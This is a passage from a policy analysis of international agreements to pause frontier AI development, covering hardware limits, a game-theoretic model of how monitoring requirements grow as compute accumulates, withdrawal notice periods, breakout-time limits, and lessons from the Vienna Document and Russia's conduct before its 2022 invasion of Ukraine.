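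An automated system would also need an exact definition of a violation. Kokotajlo expects qualified people to disagree about the hardest cases, and whoever programmed the response would have to settle those cases years in advance. Automation could be more reasonable for a narrow rule, such as a cap on the size of a training run, enforced with a temporary shutdown that people could reverse. Davidson's version, in which machines order irreversible destruction, would repeat the worst feature of the German plan, and much faster.

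### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson leans toward avoiding the problem by reversing the plan. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, a violator would have no large stock of new chips to use and would first have to build data centers, which takes a long time and is hard to hide.

He is not sure this would be safer, because it gives up the safety advantages of plentiful compute and because better algorithms could leak to secret projects more easily than chips could. His main argument is that limiting hardware is easier to reverse. A government could later decide to build more, whereas undoing a buildup would mean destroying very expensive data centers and factories in the face of fierce resistance.

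Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centers and allowed more progress in algorithms. He still sees a case for the original, because people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He and Davidson are therefore both trying to keep progress reversible. Kokotajlo is right about what can physically be undone, but a government must also be willing to undo it. Davidson doubts that one would be, and this is the stronger part of his criticism.

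A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement went further and proposed dismantling the industry that makes advanced chips. The commenter guessed that if such a deal failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if nobody else had many.

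## Response time and advance notice in an AI pause

Davidson warned that a growing stock of chips would speed up the next race if a deal collapsed. The same growth would weaken a deal that both sides were keeping. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips. The longer they pause, the faster a secret program would succeed and the less time the other country would have to respond.

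### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by borrowing the leader's ideas, and the borrowing closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At first, borrowed ideas account for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to borrow as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the other figures to them.

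During a pause, both countries continue their safety research, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so the speed of research doubles every year. A follower that broke the agreement after two years would start from the same position as on the first day, but its own research would run four times as fast. It would catch up in 5.74 months.

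Whether it would try depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Suppose that inspectors make an average of *m* findings a month when there is a secret program to find, and that the rival has a response window of *w* months. The chance that they find the program in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The rival then restarts its own program, because racing is better for it than waiting, and both countries get 1.0. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

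2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−*mw*), which is the same as

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The number ξ measures the temptation to break out. With a window of 12 months, very light monitoring is enough, at 0.383/12 or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret program and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the window.

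A country will also accept monitoring only if it loses no more from being monitored than it gains by pausing instead of racing. In the example, each country loses 27 × *m* from monitoring and gains 1.5 by pausing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
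| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the inspections. That preference begins at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months.

Deterring a breakout is also a lower standard than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent on the first day, inspectors would have to make about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for. That higher rate matters more than the minimum to anyone who thinks a successful breakout would be a catastrophe.

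### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says no evidence guides the values each country places on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Halving the monitoring cost moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, pausing would be safer and so worth more, and the agreement could last until month 25.5.

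More evenly matched rivals would have less time. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the assumed cost. The main example assumes a very weak follower, whose own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. If Parrack is right that China has about a ninth of America's compute, the real window would probably be shorter than 12 months.

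The payoffs also assume that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking a leader that has paused, which Gan's own simulation gives reason to doubt. In the simulation, the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months of the planned pause. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower has little reason to cheat.

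Gan also replaces the game's risks with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With these risks, the leader would rather let the follower win than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

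Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, because each government's best choice is to race if it expects the other to race, as in the game used earlier to illustrate Schelling's argument. Monitoring makes a pause possible, but it does not ensure that governments will trust each other to keep it.

Gan's finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates, because it holds in every version Gan tries, as long as compute keeps growing. An agreement that also froze the number of chips, as Davidson prefers, would largely stop the window from shrinking, though better algorithms could still speed up a secret program.

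### False alarms

In Gan's game, every finding is true. Gan notes that allowing false findings would require a more complicated model and could make agreement harder. A rough calculation with the same payoffs suggests that false findings would make agreement much harder.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a false alarm starts a race even though both countries are complying. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35, and the gain over racing falls from 1.5 to 1.35. The temptation ξ rises to ln(2.2/1.35), or about 0.49, while the highest rate of findings that each country will pay for falls to 0.05 a month. The countries now need a window of 9.8 months instead of 6.89, and the agreement fails in about month 8. If the chance of a false alarm is 20 percent, they need 13.6 months, which is more than they have even on the first day.

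The risk would probably grow during the pause, because inspectors who must find more real violations will usually raise more false alarms.

A government could protect itself by demanding better evidence before it restarted. Restarting leads to a race, worth 1.0, while waiting is worth 2.5 if the rival is innocent and 0.6 if it is not. With these payoffs, a government should wait unless it is at least 79 percent sure that the rival is cheating. In the earlier example, a suspicious step raised the rival's belief in a breakout from 5 percent to only 32 percent. But a government that ignores weak evidence will miss some real violations, so inspectors would have to do more to deter cheating.

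Checking an alarm also takes time. In Gan's example, if restarting takes one month, the agreement ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If it takes two, the agreement ends in month 10.9. A month spent investigating would have the same effect as a month spent restarting.

Germany faced this problem in July 1914. The General Staff's false report of Russian mobilization orders on 27 July did little harm, because Germany was not yet ready to act on such news. By 31 July it was ready to act, and a convincing false report that day might have started the war.

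### Four months' notice

When a country openly leaves an agreement, the others don't have to detect its departure, but they still need time to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends requiring countries to give four months' notice before withdrawing from a limit on training compute, and allowing withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances.

The case for four months' notice is that it would let a signatory respond in time if a country outside the agreement got enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and began building a data center for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the other country was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that an earlier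 study examined.

Finke's figure suits the country that wants to leave. The remaining signatories instead need time to decide whether to restart their own training. If they have kept their chips, four months is plenty. But everyone would spend those months lawfully recalling researchers, reconnecting clusters and preparing data. The notice period could become much like Russia's preparatory period of 1914, but with a known end date.

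The twelve-month notice period in the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this, because a departing country has to give up its large clusters during that time. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

Governments may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed its decision before the three months ended, and withdrew in 2003. Finke notes that many other parties still do not recognize that withdrawal.

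Finke proposes that the agreement last five years, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke concedes that companies expecting the agreement to end would use the time to prepare. Five years is also far longer than an agreement could last in Gan's main example, so the parties would need cheaper monitoring or fewer new chips.

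A much shorter pause would need less monitoring. By Gan's figures, a follower that started cheating on the first day of a 12-month pause would catch up with the leader only as the pause ended. The parties could then renew the pause for at most 8.6 months the first time and about 6.5 the second. At each renewal, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had advanced during the previous pause, since a cheater could otherwise continue from one pause to the next.

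### Setting limits by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would base limits on AI on how much time governments need to respond. It is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement would set its limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning systems that can improve themselves without human help or that could help someone carry out a biological attack.

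The target is so long because estimates of breakout time would be poor. If experts overestimated it by a factor of three, governments expecting three years might have only one, and governments expecting one year might have only four months.

Governments could reach the target breakout time by limiting models, chips or both, since a stronger model with fewer chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice as many. If someone leaked a better algorithm, governments would lower the limits, if necessary by destroying the weights of the best permitted models.

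This directly addresses the problem Gan describes, because governments would tighten the limits as the window shrank, though they might have to tighten them a lot. In Gan's scenario, AI that can automate machine learning engineering is 18 months of full-speed work away from AI that surpasses human scientists. Countries that paused at the first level would start with a window of 18 months, already short of the two-year target, and would have about 11 months after a year and 6.5 after two.

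Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and count its centrifuges, but nobody has a similar way to measure how far away dangerous AI is, and progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. Two governments could agree on every fact about each other's chips and still disagree about whether a breakout would take three years or one. The more worried government would then demand that the other destroy valuable models, although the owner could not prove that every copy was gone. Destroying them also could not set a country back further than the best models anyone can download, which in late 2026 were only months behind the leading ones.

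### Notice of troop movements in Europe

Cold War governments had some success with the more modest aim of making military preparations less surprising. In 1975 the members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 or more troops in advance. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) went much further. It required 35 states to reveal what their armies were doing, without reducing the size of those armies.

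A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The same rule applied to moving that many troops to points of concentration, the stage that followed mobilization in 1914. Every November, each state also had to send the others a calendar of the next year's exercises. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless its calendar listed it, and it had to announce any exercise with more than 75,000 troops a year before that calendar.

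Any state with doubts about another could demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. These inspections were stronger than the challenge inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which the accused country could block. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

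The main gap in the 42-day notice requirement was for surprise exercises, because a commander cannot test whether troops are ready after warning them that far in advance. The CSCE let states wait until such an exercise began to announce it, and they had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

The first Vienna Document extended these rules in 1990. The current version, adopted in 2011, requires notice of military activities involving at least 9,000 troops, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. It also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. The other state has 48 hours to reply, and the first can call a meeting if the answer does not satisfy it. The document is politically binding on the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the CSCE, but there is no penalty for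 ignoring it.

### Russia's refusal to explain, February 2022

Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022, when Russian troops were massing near its borders. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*). It replied a day late that it was conducting no significant activity that required notice (Interfax, *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*). Its delegation called the exercises routine and scheduled (TASS, *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*) and stayed away from the consultations that followed.

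Russia stayed away again from the meeting on 18 February 2022, six days before it invaded Ukraine. The OSCE's record, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), includes Ukraine's estimate that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near Ukraine's border and in Crimea, at least fourteen times the threshold for notice.

The Baltic states had asked Belarus about a joint exercise with Russia on Belarusian territory, which reportedly involved some 30,000 troops. Belarus attended a meeting on 14 February but maintained, in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022), that attending did not mean it accepted that the procedure applied. Some of the troops that invaded Ukraine entered from Belarus, so its attendance was not good evidence of peaceful intentions.

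The Vienna Document was already weakening before the crisis. In early January, Russia had suspended visits to check its military data, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Canada complained at the OSCE meeting that Russia regularly inspected other countries while obstructing inspections at home.

In the week before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia announced that some units had finished their exercises and were going home. Ukraine did not believe it. Russia had made similar announcements in April 2021, and then left military equipment near the border. Soldiers can return to tanks already in place much faster than they can bring tanks with them, so the 2021 withdrawal had undone only part of the preparation.

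The procedure failed to prevent the war, but Ukraine's alarm was correct, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. Russia's silence was still useful evidence, because a government that really was holding a routine exercise could easily have given the numbers and dates. Ukraine lacked a response strong enough to change Russia's plans.

The document has not recovered. Russia stopped providing data on its forces in 2023, and Security and Human Rights Monitor (2024) described the document as not operational during the war. On 6 December 2026, a Russian envoy questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

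### Declaring the movement of compute

Governments could adapt the notice rule to AI most directly by requiring operators to declare any large shift of chips from serving users to training some weeks in advance. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires notice for moving chips between sites, but not for changing what they are used for at the same site. If notice were required, any large undeclared shift would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

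The rule would make each switch easier to interpret. The step described earlier raised a rival's suspicion from 5 to 32 percent. If innocent operators declared nine out of ten such steps, and a government planning a breakout declared only one in six, as cover, the rival's suspicion would instead be about 80 percent after an undeclared step and 8 percent after a declared one. With Gan's payoffs, the rival should respond to an undeclared step and wait after a declared one, whereas suspicion of 32 percent leaves it worried and unsure.

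This works only if honest operators rarely forget to declare. They would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a cyberattack that forces them to move work between data centers. A government could use this exception as a cover, as it could use surprise exercises. The 72 hours that the Stockholm Document allowed before observers had to be invited would be far too long, because 100,000 chips could perform ten times the draft's permitted number of operations in that time. An emergency exception would have to last only minutes, or apply only to small numbers of chips.

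The Stockholm threshold also covered only troops in a single exercise under one command. A government could divide a large exercise into several smaller ones, and an AI developer could divide a training run among several companies or dates. The AI rule should therefore add up all the computation that goes into a model and its predecessors.

A yearly calendar of planned training runs would be easy to copy and help inspectors decide where to look. The inspection quota would not suit an agreement between two countries. If each could inspect the other only once a year, on an unpredictable date, an inspection would meet Gan's condition on the first day only if it had about a 38 percent chance of finding a secret program. By month 24, it would need about an 80 percent chance.

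### Restarting in stages

Notice would be especially important at the end of a pause. If all limits ended on one day, each government would want every chip connected and every researcher in place by then, and would see its rival preparing in the same way. Finke expects the parties to raise the limit gradually instead.

Suppose two countries tripled their limit on training runs every six months, starting from 10^24 FLOP. The limit would pass 10^26 at the fifth step, after two and a half years. A country that moved to the next step early would gain a model trained with three times as much computation as its rival's, instead of the hundred times as much it could gain if the limit rose to 10^26 in a single step. With less to gain from going first, both countries could tolerate more suspicion. Inspectors could also use each interval to check that neither side had skipped ahead, and both governments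 could stop if a new model proved dangerous.

But a country that decided to ignore the stages could still train on all its chips at once. Tarar's objection to staged mobilization also applies, since a country that gained more from the first two steps might demand better terms for the third.

Several failures of the Vienna Document would probably recur in an AI pause. A country that switched its chips back to serving users but left the fast cables in place would resemble Russia in April 2021. Inspectors should check the cables before anyone calls it a withdrawal. Rules that need everyone's consent are also hard to update. The text of the Vienna Document has not changed since 2011, partly because Russia attached conditions to modernizing it, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A limit on training compute would especially need updates, because better algorithms would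 steadily weaken it.

A signatory could also refuse to explain itself, as Russia did. Its rival would have a stronger response than Ukraine had, because it could restart its own training. But the rival would still have to judge whether the signatory was hiding a breakout or protecting an unrelated secret, such as military work in the same data center. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which sites were sensitive and what else inspectors could check there.
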